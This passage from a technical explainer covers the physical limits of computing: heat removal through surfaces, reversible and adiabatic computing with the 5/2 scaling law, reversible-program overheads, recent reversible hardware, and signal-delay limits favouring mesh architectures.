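Making the slab thicker than this adds elements but no computing speed. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) states the same limit in terms of power, which must enter through the enclosing surface just as heat must leave through it. In a large irreversible machine, only a volume equal to that of an outer shell can compute. The rest can still serve as memory if the stored bits hardly ever decay.

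Frank and Knight note that their main results do not depend on the energy cost of erasure. The surface law is stated in bits, so most of the philosophical dispute does not affect it. Under Norton's weak erasure, for example, a trace of the old value remains in the surroundings, and that trace must still leave the machine or take up room inside it.

The law assumes that ρ has a fixed maximum for any given technology, whereas Bekenstein's bound allows more bits per unit of volume in a larger region. Frank and Knight concede that a technology able to exploit this might change the whole analysis. They set the possibility aside because the bound may not be achievable, which seems reasonable for anything made of atoms.

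### How much heat a surface can pass

Frank and Knight start from the ordinary air-cooled chip of 1997, which rarely shed more than 100 watts per square centimetre, or 3.5×10²² bits a second at room temperature. Forced water cooling can remove more heat. Zhirnov and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in which Tuckerman and Pease removed 790 watts per square centimetre by running water through microscopic channels in a piece of silicon. They give about 1,000 watts per square centimetre as the estimated limit for convection from a silicon surface and, for comparison, roughly 6,000 for the surface of the Sun.

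Drexler's design for cooling nanocomputers uses coolant channels that branch repeatedly, like blood vessels, through a slab up to a centimetre thick. He calculates that it removes at least 10 kilowatts per square centimetre at 273 K, or 3.8×10²⁴ bits a second. This is nearly 13 times what Tuckerman and Pease measured, but Zhirnov and colleagues quote the same figure as a theoretical maximum for three-dimensional systems.

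Frank and Knight go further and imagine a coolant that carries one bit per cubic ångström, about the volume of an atom, and moves through the machine at one metre a second. It would remove 10²⁶ bits a second per square centimetre. This assumption is generous, because liquid water at room temperature has a total entropy of only about 0.4 bits per cubic ångström, and a coolant can remove only the difference between the entropy it brings in and the entropy it takes out. The coolant would also fill most of the machine.

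| Cooling method | Bits per second per cm² | Heat per cm² | Thickness of the example device it could cool at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chip, 1997 | 3.5×10²² | 100 W | 2 nm |
| Water in silicon microchannels, 1981 | 2.8×10²³ | 790 W | 16 nm |
| Drexler's branching channels (design) | 3.8×10²⁴ | 10 kW | 0.2 µm |
| Atomic-density coolant at 1 m/s (hypothetical) | 10²⁶ | 290 kW | 6 µm |

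Sending the unwanted bits out as data instead of heat would be far too slow. Frank and Knight estimate that optical fibres a millimetre wide, each signalling at 100 GHz, could remove about 10¹³ bits per second per square centimetre. Even the air-cooled chip removes entropy 3.5 billion times faster.

The number of operations a given flux allows depends on how much entropy each operation produces. Chips in 1997 produced at least a million bits of entropy each time a device switched, so with air cooling they could perform at most 3.5×10¹⁶ operations per second per square centimetre. An ideal irreversible device, which produces one bit of entropy for each bit it discards, could perform 3.5×10²² with the same cooling.

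### The example device

For a solid cubic centimetre of the example device, the number of interlocks times their speed times the heat of each operation comes to

2.5×10¹⁹ × 10¹⁰ × 2×10⁻²¹ = 5×10⁸ watts.

That is half a gigawatt, the output of a medium-sized power station, from a volume the size of a sugar cube. Dividing Drexler's 10 kilowatts per square centimetre by this figure gives a thickness of 0.2 micrometres, or about 58 layers of interlocks. A single layer gives off 170 watts per square centimetre, already more than the air-cooled chip can shed.

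The example device works reversibly, so its heat comes from friction rather than erasure. At full speed this makes little difference. An ideal irreversible device of the same size and speed, giving off kT ln 2 per operation, would reach the limit at 0.14 micrometres. A reversible device has an advantage only when it runs more slowly.

The 0.2 micrometres is the total thickness of working interlocks, which could be spread between the coolant channels of Drexler's one-centimetre slab instead of sitting in one solid layer. If interlocks filled the slab, only one in 50,000 could run at full speed. Alternatively, all of them could run more slowly. With one bit discarded per operation, they could average about 150 kHz, well below the clock speed of a 1980s home computer.

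The thickness depends heavily on the design. Drexler's million-interlock benchmark computer gives off only about a megawatt per cubic centimetre, so a solid mass of such computers would reach the limit at 0.1 millimetres. That is 500 times thicker, but still only about the thickness of a sheet of paper. Most of the increase comes from the computer's slower clock, since an interlock running at a tenth of the speed gives off about a hundredth of the heat.

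Heat loss grows only with surface area, which is a hard limit on any machine that keeps producing entropy. The thickness at which a machine reaches that limit depends on how well its coolant is engineered. Frank and Knight also consider moving their atomic-density coolant at a tenth of the speed of light. That would remove 3×10³³ bits a second per square centimetre, and a block of the example device could then be about 170 metres thick before it had to slow down. Nobody knows how to push that much material through a working computer at that speed. With the cooling systems that have been designed in detail, rod logic reaches the limit at sizes too small to see.

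### Cooling by radiation

In space there is no air or water to take the heat away for good, so a machine has to radiate it. A black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67×10⁻⁸. If a ball of radius r produces P watts in every cubic metre, its temperature settles when the heat produced equals the heat radiated:

(4/3)πr³P = 4πr²σT⁴.

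The largest radius that keeps the ball at or below a temperature T is therefore 3σT⁴/P. Sandberg takes 1,000 K as a rough maximum for molecular machinery, which gives a radius of 170/P kilometres. Simulated molecular gears may begin to fail at 600 K, and using that maximum instead reduces the radius to 22/P kilometres.

A ball one kilometre in radius at 1,000 K could produce no more than 170 watts of heat per cubic metre, roughly an eighth of what a resting human body produces. An Earth-sized ball at the same temperature could produce only 0.027 watts per cubic metre. If that ball were made of the example device, only one interlock in 2×10¹⁶ could run at full speed at any moment. Sandberg concludes that even quite low rates of heat production either limit a machine to the size of an asteroid or require strict rationing of its activity.

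A network can discard bits faster if it runs hotter. The heat its surface radiates grows as T⁴, but the heat released per discarded bit grows as T, so the rate at which it can discard bits grows only as T³. Going from 300 K to 1,000 K multiplies the heat radiated by 123 and the bits discarded by 37.

### Fins and spreading out

Adding fins seems like an obvious way to shed more heat. Air-cooled chips have them because air takes up heat poorly and the chip's own surface is too small. Radiators can do the same job in space. Sandberg suggests pumping coolant from the computing core to large radiators, and for a planet-sized machine he imagines a ring of radiator sails in synchronous orbit, with pipes running down to the ground.

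All this makes it easier to get rid of heat that has already left the core. But heat must cross the core's enclosing surface to reach the fins, and the flux there cannot exceed ρv. Once the coolant crossing that surface carries as much heat as it can hold, adding more fins outside makes no difference. Earley adds that folding the machine's own surface does not help either, because heat that leaves a fold still has to pass through the convex surface stretched over it.

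Spreading the parts out helps because it enlarges the surface that encloses them. A cubic centimetre of the example device, rolled out into a film 0.2 micrometres thick, would cover five square metres, and Drexler's cooling could keep all of it running at full speed. In space, the same interlocks would have to be spaced out over a sheet of about 4,400 square metres that radiated from both faces at 1,000 K.

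Spreading the computer into a film delays communication between its parts. Light takes about 7.5 nanoseconds to cross the five-square-metre film, or 75 cycles of a 10 GHz clock, compared with a third of a cycle for the original cube. The delay hardly matters for some work, such as the projects Frank and Knight mention that factor large numbers on computers scattered across the Internet. It matters a great deal in simulating a physical system, where each part needs its neighbours' results at every step. They find that when an irreversible machine simulates a grid N cells on a side, the time per step grows in proportion to N if the machine's width can grow no faster than the grid's, but only as the cube root of N if its parts can spread out freely.

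## Reversible computing and how far it avoids the heat limit

The surface law limits how fast a machine can get rid of entropy, so a machine that made no entropy could run all its elements at full speed at any size. Nobody knows how to build one, but engineers have designed elements that make less entropy the more slowly they run. A large, slow machine made of these elements can compute far more in total than an irreversible machine of the same size with the same cooling.

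### A gate that discards nothing

An operation is logically reversible if its outputs always determine its inputs. NOR, AND and OR are not logically reversible, as IEEE's *Reversible Computing* points out.

The Toffoli gate is reversible. It takes three inputs, a, b and c, leaves a and b unchanged, and flips c if a and b are both 1. A second Toffoli gate flips c back under the same conditions, so it undoes the first. If c starts at 1, the third output is 0 when a and b are both 1, and 1 otherwise. This is the NAND function, so Toffoli gates are enough to build any logical function.

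According to *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (Earley, 2021), Landauer had already described this gate in 1961, but he thought reversible computing was a dead end. The gate outputs a and b along with the answer, and the machine has to keep them. A long calculation produces more leftovers like these at every step until they fill the memory.

### Why slow operation makes less heat

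Logical reversibility removes the heat of erasure but not the heat of friction. The drag on a sliding rod is roughly proportional to its speed, and so is the energy needed to move it a fixed distance. Similarly, moving a charge Q through a resistance r in a time t takes a current of Q/t. This produces (Q/t)² × r × t = Q²r/t of heat, so taking twice as long halves the heat.

Engineers call this gradual style of operation adiabatic. In an ordinary chip, a transistor switches on while there is a voltage across it, and the charge rushes through. An adiabatic circuit never does this. Its resonant power supply raises and lowers the voltages gradually, like a pendulum, and recovers most of the energy at the end of each swing.

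Frank and Knight write the entropy made by one operation as

S = β/t,

where t is the time the operation takes and β is the entropy coefficient, which depends on the technology. For rod logic at room temperature they calculate 0.070 bits per gigahertz. An interlock running at 10 GHz therefore makes 0.7 bits of entropy per operation, and one running at 1 GHz makes 0.07. The quantum transistor has a coefficient of 1.2 in the same units and helical logic 10⁻⁵. For the best silicon available in 1997, the figure is about six million.

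A circuit has to be both adiabatic and logically reversible to save much energy. According to *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing adiabatic circuits, an adiabatic gate that erases a bit loses all the energy stored on the wire, not just kT ln 2. This is because the charge can return to the supply only if the circuit can undo the step that put it there.

Building the circuit from better devices would not remove this problem. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Mike Frank on reversible computing*, Frank argues that a bit needs about 40 kT of energy to survive thermal noise reliably. An irreversible device loses that energy as heat at each operation, whatever it is made of. A reversible device needs just as much energy to hold the bit but can reuse most of it.

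Frank's figure of 40 kT is consistent with the experiments that came close to kT ln 2. Those experiments erased bits slowly, by lowering a barrier and gently pushing each bit's contents across it, whereas ordinary logic dissipates the energy as heat.

### The 5/2 law

How much a reversible machine gains from running slowly depends on its size. In a slab of thickness d that has n elements per cubic centimetre and loses heat through one face, at most F units of entropy can leave through each square centimetre of that face per second.

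1. An element performing f operations a second takes 1/f seconds over each, so each operation makes βf bits of entropy.
2. The element therefore makes βf² bits a second.
3. There are nd elements beneath each square centimetre of surface, and together they make ndβf² bits a second.
4. The slab reaches the heat limit when this equals F, so the highest speed it can sustain is

f = √(F/(nβd)).

In a reversible slab, the speed of each element falls as one over the square root of the slab's thickness. In an irreversible slab it falls faster, as one over the thickness, because each operation releases at least a fixed minimum of heat no matter how slowly the element runs.

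The total output per square centimetre is the number of elements times their speed, ndf, or √(nFd/β). A cube of side d has a face of area d², so its total output is

d² × √(nFd/β) = d^(5/2) × √(nF/β).

The output of a cube-shaped irreversible machine with side d grows only as d². Doubling d multiplies the reversible machine's output by 5.7 and the irreversible machine's by 4.

Drexler's cooling could keep only a 0.2-micrometre layer of the example device running at full speed. A block one centimetre thick is 50,000 times thicker, so its interlocks must slow down by a factor of √50,000, or about 224, to 45 MHz. Ignoring the space taken up by coolant channels, each square centimetre of the block then performs about 1.1×10²⁷ operations a second. That is roughly 290 times the 3.8×10²⁴ that an irreversible block with the same cooling could perform if each operation released exactly the Landauer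 limit of heat.

Slowing every interlock also yields much more computation for the same heat than turning most of them off. If one interlock in 50,000 ran at 10 GHz and the rest stood still, the block would give off the same heat but do only 1/224 as much computation.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact properties of rod logic. Because β appears under a square root, a tenfold error in the energy per operation would change the factor of 290 only about threefold. If irreversible devices must release 40 kT per operation, as Frank argues, the advantage is closer to 17,000.

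The gain is in total output, but any single chain of steps runs 224 times slower than it would on a lone interlock. The block therefore suits work that can be split into many parallel parts. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives AI as an example, since its computations often run in parallel and more chips can make up for slower ones.

Simulating a grid N cells on a side is an intermediate case, because the work is parallel but neighbouring cells must exchange data. Frank and Knight find that if the machine is no wider than the grid, the time per step grows as √N for a reversible machine and as N for an irreversible one. If the parts can spread out freely, the times grow as N^(1/4) and N^(1/3) respectively. Ignoring constant factors, on a grid a billion cells wide the reversible machine would be about 32,000 times faster in the compact case but less than six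 times faster in the spread-out one. Most of the advantage of reversibility therefore depends on keeping the machine compact.

### Where reversible machines overtake irreversible ones

A reversible element at full speed may make more entropy than an irreversible one, so the reversible machine wins only above a certain size. Suppose the irreversible machine makes S bits of entropy per operation and uses the same cooling. Its output per square centimetre is F/S. Setting this equal to √(nFd/β) gives the number of reversible elements needed beneath each square centimetre:

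nd = Fβ/S².

Frank and Knight converted this number into a thickness for several technologies. One of the irreversible technologies they compared is RSFQ, a fast superconducting logic that generates about 21,000 bits of entropy per operation.

| Reversible technology | Thickness needed to beat 1997 silicon with air cooling | To beat RSFQ with Drexler's cooling | To beat the best possible irreversible machine with atomic-density coolant |
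|---|---|---|---|
| Best silicon of 1997 | 0.21 mm | 52 m | 4 astronomical units |
| Quantum transistor | one layer | one layer | 1.2 mm |
| Rod logic | one layer | one layer | 2.8 µm |
| Helical logic | one layer | one layer | 0.1 mm |

"One layer" means that a single layer of devices, even a sparse one, is enough. An astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so reversible silicon would need to be the size of the inner solar system to beat a perfect irreversible machine. At that size, each gate would perform about 170 operations a second, but the machine would collapse under its own gravity long before it got that large.

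Cooling worse than that of the hypothetical coolant in the last column lowers the thickness at which the reversible machine overtakes the irreversible one, because it reduces the irreversible machine's performance more. With Drexler's cooling, rod logic running at 10 GHz would overtake the best possible irreversible machine at about 0.15 micrometres, just above the thickness at which heat becomes a problem.

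The formula also assumes that the devices can run as fast as it requires. At the crossover, both machines make one bit per operation, so rod logic has to run at 14 GHz. If it can run no faster than the 10 GHz of Drexler's design, the slab has to be 4 micrometres thick instead of 2.8. Helical logic would have to run at 100 THz, which Frank and Knight doubt is possible. At 10 GHz, its thickness rises from 0.1 millimetres to about a metre. Frank and Knight expect their figures to be right to within about a factor of ten. All the thicknesses should also be somewhat larger, because it can take several reversible operations to do the work of one irreversible operation.

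The silicon-against-silicon entry was the one with commercial promise in 1997. Its thickness of 0.21 millimetres is only about 200 layers of circuitry, and Frank and Knight thought such a machine could already be worth building for large simulations. Industry wasn't interested, according to Quanta Magazine, because ordinary chips were still improving exponentially.

### Earley's bound

The 5/2 law holds for devices whose entropy per operation is β/t. Frank and Knight suspected that no device could do better, but didn't prove it. Earley tried to prove it in 2020 and concluded that no machine, classical or quantum, can sustain a rate of computing that grows faster than √(AV), where A is the area of its enclosing surface and V is its volume. For a cube of side d, this limit grows as √(d² × d³) = d^(5/2), which matches the 5/2 law.

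The argument is shortest for a Brownian computer, in which each step is a chemical reaction that random thermal motion drives both forwards and backwards. Fuel makes forward steps slightly more common. Let g be the total number of steps per second in both directions, and let the bias b be the fraction of steps that go forwards minus the fraction that go backwards. The machine then makes bg net forward steps per second.

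The ratio of forward to backward steps is (1 + b)/(1 − b), and each net step forward creates an amount of entropy equal to k times the natural logarithm of this ratio. For a small bias that is about 2kb. The whole machine therefore makes 2kb²g of entropy a second. If its surface can pass P watts at temperature T, it can get rid of at most P/T, so

2kb²g ≤ P/T,

and the net rate of computing satisfies

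bg ≤ √(Pg/2kT).

P grows with the surface area A and g with the volume V, which gives √(AV). Earley also shows that it is best to give every reaction the same bias, much as it was best to slow all the interlocks equally.

Brownian elements have the same tradeoff between speed and heat as Frank and Knight's devices. If a single step in either direction takes t₀, a net step at bias b takes t₀/b and generates entropy inversely proportional to that time. The constant of proportionality, called the entropy coefficient, is 2kt₀ for a Brownian element at small bias.

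If its elements are slow, a reversible computer can need to be quite large before it outperforms an irreversible one. A Brownian computer produces less than one bit of entropy per net step only if its bias is below one third, meaning that it takes fewer than two steps forward for each step back. Earley gives the example of a ball one metre in radius, made of particles 10 nanometres across that each take one step a second, with a surface that radiates 500 watts per square metre. This cooling allows a bias of about 0.4. At that bias, each net step produces around 1.3 bits of entropy at room temperature, so the ball does no better than an ideal irreversible machine with the same cooling. The two would perform equally at a radius of about 1.6 metres.

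The Brownian computer also seems to avoid Norton's objection that each step must create several k of entropy to finish reliably. That minimum applies if every step has to finish before the next one starts. A Brownian computer can slip backwards any number of times, as long as it drifts forwards overall.

Earley models the moving parts of classical machines in general as bodies that collide with the particles around them. If the parts move fast compared with those particles, the power they lose to drag grows as the cube of their speed, and the machine's output grows only with its surface area. If the parts are heavy and slow, the power lost grows as the square of their speed, and output can grow as √(AV).

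The quantum case needs more assumptions. Earley considers a quantum computer that follows an exact sequence of states while its warm surroundings disturb it. The machine has to keep checking whether it is still in a valid state and correct itself if it isn't. Over very short intervals, the chance of an error grows as the square of the time since the last check, so checking twice as often halves the error rate (the quantum Zeno effect). Each correction creates entropy, which has to leave through the surface. Earley uses the Margolus–Levitin theorem to set a maximum rate for the checks, which grows with the machine's energy and hence with its volume. Combining the two limits gives √(AV).

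The derivation assumes that disturbances are random and uncorrelated, that the parts of the machine rarely interact between checks, and that the machine's density has a maximum. The checks must also be frequent enough for the Zeno effect to work. If they aren't, the chance of an error grows in proportion to time, more frequent checking no longer helps, and the output grows only with surface area, as in an irreversible machine.

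The use of the Margolus–Levitin theorem is a weak point, since Jordan showed that the theorem doesn't strictly limit the number of operations. The scaling may still hold, because it needs only a maximum speed for each part of the machine and a maximum rate of checks per unit of volume. The technology could set those limits instead of the theorem.

Both the classical and the quantum derivations assume that the elements work independently, and making them cooperate adds overhead. The bound also changes for machines so massive that they approach gravitational collapse.

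### The overhead of reversible programs

A reversible machine still has to deal with the leftover data that discouraged Landauer. Charles Bennett found the first way to do this in 1973. The machine runs the program forwards and keeps a history of everything an ordinary computer would have discarded. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which is a reversible operation. Finally, it runs the program backwards, which uses up the history and returns the rest of the memory to its original state, leaving only the input and the answer.

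This method takes twice as long as the original program. Memory is the more serious problem, because the history grows with every step. Frank and Knight point out that memory takes up space, so each processor needs a volume proportional to t to run a program of t steps. Longer programs therefore leave room for fewer processors in the machine.

Bennett's 1989 method needs much less memory but takes more time. It divides the program into segments and saves the state of the computation, called a checkpoint, at the end of each. To reach checkpoint 2, the machine runs segments 1 and 2, then undoes segment 1 to free the memory that checkpoint 1 occupied. This takes three stages of work for two segments. Applying the same pattern to pairs of segments takes nine stages for four segments, and applying it again takes 27 for eight. Earley reproduces Bennett's schedule for eight segments, in which the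 machine never holds more than four checkpoints besides the starting state.

In general, 2ⁿ segments take 3ⁿ stages and n + 1 checkpoints. A program of about a million segments needs only 21 checkpoints but takes about 3,300 times as much work. The running time grows as the number of steps to the power 1.58. Frank and Knight calculate that a minute of computing at 100 million instructions a second would take about a year this way.

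An overhead this large can cancel the benefit of reversible hardware. The one-centimetre block had an advantage of about 290, and Bennett's method has an overhead of about that size, (3/2)¹⁴ or 292, on a program of around 16,000 (2¹⁴) segments. Longer segments reduce the number of stages, but each segment then needs a longer history.

Later methods reduced either running time or memory use but increased the other. Variants of the 1989 method bring the exponent of 1.58 arbitrarily close to 1, but their memory use grows exponentially as the exponent approaches 1. In 1997 Lange, McKenzie and Tapp showed how to simulate any program reversibly with almost no extra memory, though in the worst case the running time grows exponentially. Frank and Josie Ammer proved in the same year that no fully general method can keep both time and memory proportional to those of the original program. Their proof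 covers methods that work whatever basic operations the simulated machine has, so a method that exploits a particular set of operations might still be possible.

These overheads come from automatically converting arbitrary irreversible programs. Someone who writes a program to be reversible from the start can often avoid them. Ordinary addition turns 3 and 4 into 7 and discards both inputs. Bennett's method would keep both, but keeping the 4 alongside the 7 is enough to recover the 3, and the same program run backwards performs subtraction.

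*Reversibility for Efficient Computing* (Frank 1999) describes efficient reversible programs for sorting, searching, arithmetic and problems on matrices and graphs. One of the programs simulates a quantum wave in time proportional to the number of steps, without accumulating leftover data. Physical simulations suit reversible machines well because the laws being simulated are reversible. For many other problems, it is unclear whether the best reversible program would beat an irreversible machine.

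A program on reversible hardware can still erase some bits. In the one-centimetre block, each operation releases about 9×10⁻²⁴ J through friction, which is 1/290 of the Landauer limit. If the program erased one bit every 290 operations, erasure would produce as much heat as friction. Earley notes that the machine would need to handle these erasures separately from its ordinary logic to avoid losing the full energy of each bit.

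### Errors, leaks and outside noise

In the early 1980s Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described a computer that would need no power once started. Perfectly elastic balls would glide over a frictionless table and bounce off walls and one another, with the presence or absence of a ball representing 1 or 0. Bennett calculated that even with perfect balls and perfect aim, the changing gravitational pull of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the motion within a few hundred collisions. A real machine therefore has to correct its errors, which produces entropy.

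According to Earley's analysis, if a small machine can cope with noise from outside, so can a large one. The noise has to enter through the same surface that heat leaves by, so the entropy it causes and the capacity to remove entropy both grow with the surface area.

Errors that start inside the machine are harder to deal with. Thermal fluctuations and radioactive decay happen throughout the volume, and the machine has to keep repairing the damage however slowly it computes. If each element makes λ bits of entropy a second in this way, an operation that takes time t makes β/t + λt bits in total. Slowing down reduces this total only until the two terms are equal, where it reaches its minimum of 2√(βλ). In a slab, the repairs alone take up all the cooling at a thickness of F/(nλ). Beyond that thickness, only part of the volume can be active, and the reversible machine's output grows with its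 surface area, like that of an irreversible one.

For molecular elements, this thickness could be very large. A typical molecular bond has one thermal error in 30 billion operations. At that rate, each repair in the one-centimetre block would have to release about 100 million bits of entropy for repairs to produce as much entropy as friction. Breaking every bond in an interlock and wasting all the energy would release roughly three million bits. Error correction is therefore a minor source of heat in a block this size, at least for errors caused by thermal motion.

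In silicon, the equivalent problem is serious because current leaks through transistors even when they are idle. In 2000, Frank developed an adiabatic circuit style called 2LAL. In simulations, it used as little as one electronvolt per transistor per cycle, about 56 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. Leakage prevented the figure from falling further.

### Reversible hardware by 2026

Researchers at MIT built the first reversible processors in the 1990s. Tick, from 1996, had a reversible instruction set but ran on ordinary circuits. FlatTop, from the same year, was an adiabatic chip whose array of cells imitated colliding billiard balls. Pendulum, completed in 1999, was a 12-bit adiabatic processor. These chips showed that engineers could design a complete processor on reversible principles, but they relied on external power supplies, which are an important part of the energy budget.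 The power supply has to recover the energy from every cycle, store it and return it with little loss. In MIRI's interview, Frank calls designing good resonators a quite difficult engineering problem in itself.

Frank later started a research group at Sandia National Laboratories. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* presents results for a simple 2LAL circuit, but these also come from simulation.

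Vaire Computing's Ice River chip combined the resonator and the logic. According to eeNews Europe, Vaire focused on the resonator for this first chip and deliberately kept the logic simple, with little more than adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a row. Kahn (2025) reported in May that Vaire expected to halve the electricity needed for many computations, though nobody outside the company had yet verified that figure. The August test showed less, the 30 percent that Science News reported.

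Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, with data moving at 500 MHz. If each factor is an ordinary circuit's energy use divided by Ice River's, the adder saved 29 percent, which agrees with Science News, and the capacitors saved 44 percent. The adder is the better guide to what a computer would save because the capacitors did no logic.

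Superconducting circuits have almost no electrical resistance and could in principle recover much more. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) analyses a circuit design that would recycle about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, though this figure is calculated rather than measured on a chip. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy. It stores its value in a tiny whirlpool of current and works at −269 °C, so the energy needed for cooling removes much of its advantage over ordinary chips. If the minimum is the Landauer limit at that temperature, the total with an ideal refrigerator would be five times the limit at room temperature, and a real refrigerator would raise it further. Because the device is a memory bit, the result shows how little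 energy a circuit can use to change a stored value, not how much energy reversible logic can recover.

Frank identified a more basic gap in the MIRI interview, which he gave before he joined Vaire. He said nobody had yet shown that a physical system can pass through a long, complicated sequence of states, with many parts interacting, without losing a significant share of its energy. A computer has to do this, and Frank compared it to a roller coaster coasting along a very twisty track. A crystal spinning in empty space can turn billions of times while losing almost no energy, but it only repeats the same short cycle. He expected that a computer could also run with very little loss, mainly because every attempt to prove otherwise had failed, but he thought the engineering was far harder than many of the field's early enthusiasts had assumed.

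## Signal delay and the space taken by wiring

Spreading a machine out makes it easier to cool, but its signals then have to travel further. The faster the elements run, the more steps they complete while a signal is travelling. The links that carry the signals also take up space that could hold computing elements, and in a very large machine they can fill nearly all of it.

### The delay ratio

Sandberg compares the time a signal needs to cross a system with the time of one local step:

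delay ratio = size / (signal speed × time of one step).

If the ratio is well below 1, a result from any part of the machine can reach any other part in time for the next step, so the machine works as a single unit. If it is far above 1, an element that needs distant data has to wait many steps or do other work in the meantime.

A step at 10 GHz lasts a tenth of a nanosecond. In that time, light travels 3 centimetres and a push through a diamond rod travels 1.7 micrometres. A one-centimetre block of the example device therefore has a delay ratio of 0.3 if light carries its signals and about 5,900 if rods do. A rod-logic machine much larger than a bacterium would need electrical or optical links for its long-distance signals.

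| System | Signal | Time of one step | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor, about 1 cm | electrical, a tenth of light speed | 1 ns | 0.3 |
| Drexler's benchmark computer, 400 nm | sound in diamond | 1 ns | 0.02 |
| Block of the example device, 1 cm | light | 0.1 ns | 0.3 |
| Same block | sound in diamond | 0.1 ns | 5,900 |
| Same block, slowed to 45 MHz by heat | light | 22 ns | 0.0015 |
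| Internet, 1,000 km | light | 1 ms | 3 |
| Internet, 1,000 km | light | 1 ns | 3 million |

The microprocessor figure comes from a later blog post by Sandberg, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* In 1999 he had put it at 0.01 or less. Even in good wires, electrical signals travel at about half the speed of light, according to Frank and Knight. In wires with noticeable resistance, the delay grows as the square of the length unless circuits along the wire regenerate the signal.

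The internet appears twice because its ratio depends on what counts as a step. Sandberg's value of about 3 implies a step of roughly a millisecond. If a step is instead one clock cycle of a single computer on the network, the ratio is about a million times higher. How much a high ratio matters depends on the task. Sandberg notes that a minute's delay is usually acceptable for an e-mail but not for a frame of video.

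If the ratio has to stay near 1 and signals move at light speed, the machine's radius can be at most half the distance light covers in a step, or a quarter if a reply has to come back within the same step. At 10 GHz that is 1.5 centimetres, or 7.5 millimetres with a reply. A planet-sized machine with a radius of 6,000 kilometres could take only 25 steps a second. Larger or faster machines must be divided into smaller groups that each stay synchronized internally and exchange results on a slower timescale.

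### Why large machines should be meshes

A mesh is an array of processing units in which each unit exchanges signals only with its nearest neighbours. Frank and Knight argue that any large enough general-purpose computer should have this layout. A signal takes so long to cross a large machine that examining, rerouting or processing it along the way would add little to the delay. It therefore makes sense to place some logic at regular intervals along every path a signal might take, which produces a mesh.

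Each unit should be about as wide as the distance a signal travels during some minimal piece of processing. Inside a unit, where delays are short, layouts other than a mesh may work better. On 1990s chips, ten gate delays took a few nanoseconds, so a unit would have been a few feet across and a mesh would have needed a very large computer. In one cycle of a 100 GHz superconducting circuit, light travels only 3 millimetres, so several units would fit on one chip. For the example device, ten steps at full speed allow a unit about 30 centimetres wide if light carries the signals, but only 17 micrometres wide if rods do.

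Vitanyi (1987), in *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers*, proved that many obvious alternatives to a mesh network get worse as they grow. Suppose N nodes, each of unit volume, are packed into a ball of radius R.

1. A ball of radius R/2 has an eighth of the volume, so at least seven eighths of the nodes lie more than R/2 away from any given node.
2. The average distance between two nodes is therefore at least 7R/16.
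3. If a message can get from any node to any other in at most D links, the links along its route must average at least 7R/16D in length.
4. In a network where every link has an equivalent position, no link can be short without making another one long, so the same minimum applies to the average of all links.

One popular design of the time, the hypercube, gives each of 2ⁿ nodes an n-bit label and links any two nodes whose labels differ in one bit. A message crosses at most n links. For the 4,096 routers of the Connection Machine, a parallel computer of the 1980s, the minimum average link length was about a third of a node's width, which was no constraint. At 2³⁰ nodes it is about 9 widths, and at 2⁶⁰ nearly 5,000. In a mesh, link length does not depend on the number of nodes.

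The proof holds even if links have no thickness and can pass through anything, so replacing wires with light beams doesn't avoid the limit. The limit doesn't apply to a network shaped like a branching tree, because only the few links near the root have to be long. But then all traffic between the two halves of the machine must pass through the root.

The same geometry rules out machines that try every possible answer at once. Testing all combinations of 300 yes-or-no choices in parallel would take 2³⁰⁰ processors. If each were as small as one interlock, they would fill a ball about 280,000 light years in radius.

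Bilardi and Preparata, in *Horizons of Parallel Computation* (1993), similarly concluded from the speed of light and the size of devices that only networks that link neighbouring processors, such as the mesh, can keep growing without losing efficiency. They also concluded that latency hiding (giving a processor other work while it waits for data) must eventually fail. In *Processor-Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation* (1995), they found that a hundred processors can sometimes be more than a hundred times as fast as one. A single processor with a large memory has to fetch much of its data from far away, while many processors can each keep a share of the data close by.

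Sorting shows how much the third dimension helps. An item may start in one corner of the machine and belong in the opposite corner, so sorting takes at least as many steps as the machine is wide. With N items, one per unit, the time grows as N^(1/2) on a flat mesh and N^(1/3) on a three-dimensional one. For a billion items, that is about 32,000 steps on the flat mesh and 1,000 on the three-dimensional one, ignoring constant factors. Because of heat, only a reversible machine can keep this advantage at large sizes, and a reversible mesh slows down further when its units must wait for each other.

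Messages in a mesh might pile up at busy units. Blake (2026), in *Energy-Time Optimal Decoding Using Expander-Graph LDPC Codes and Mesh Network Architecture*, considers programs made of N tasks, each of which exchanges messages with at most a fixed number of others. In the three-dimensional version, each message travels up or down, then left or right, then back or forth. Blake proves that the tasks can always be arranged so that no unit has to hold more than about log N messages at once. Each unit's volume then has to grow only as (log N)², so it quadruples when the mesh grows from a million units to a trillion. The three-dimensional result assumes, without proof, that all the parts of a unit will fold into a compact cube.

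Distance already affects programming on at least one existing machine, the CS-2, whose processors form a grid on a single silicon wafer. *Unstructured Hydrodynamics on Spatial Dataflow Architectures* (2026) predicts performance on the CS-2 with a model that counts how many processors each message has to pass through, because ordinary models that ignore distance don't fit the machine.

### The limits on any parallel machine

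Signals from one point can reach a volume that grows only as t³ in a time t, which limits how fast any parallel computer can work. If an answer depends on n inputs and storage has a maximum density, the time needed to compute the answer grows at least as n^(1/3). The volume can also hold at most about t³ processors, which together perform at most about t⁴ operations in that time, so a job of W operations takes a time of at least about W^(1/4). *Realizable Circuit Complexity* (Prada and Mali, 2025) traces both results to a note by Fisher.

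Prada and Mali add a limit based on surface area. Only about t² bits can cross the surface of the region at any one moment, so if all n input bits have to enter at once, the time must grow as n^(1/2) instead of n^(1/3), a difference of a factor of 100 for a trillion bits. But a machine that reads its input gradually, or already has it in memory, only has to satisfy Fisher's limit. Blake's model, for example, lets the inputs start anywhere inside the machine.

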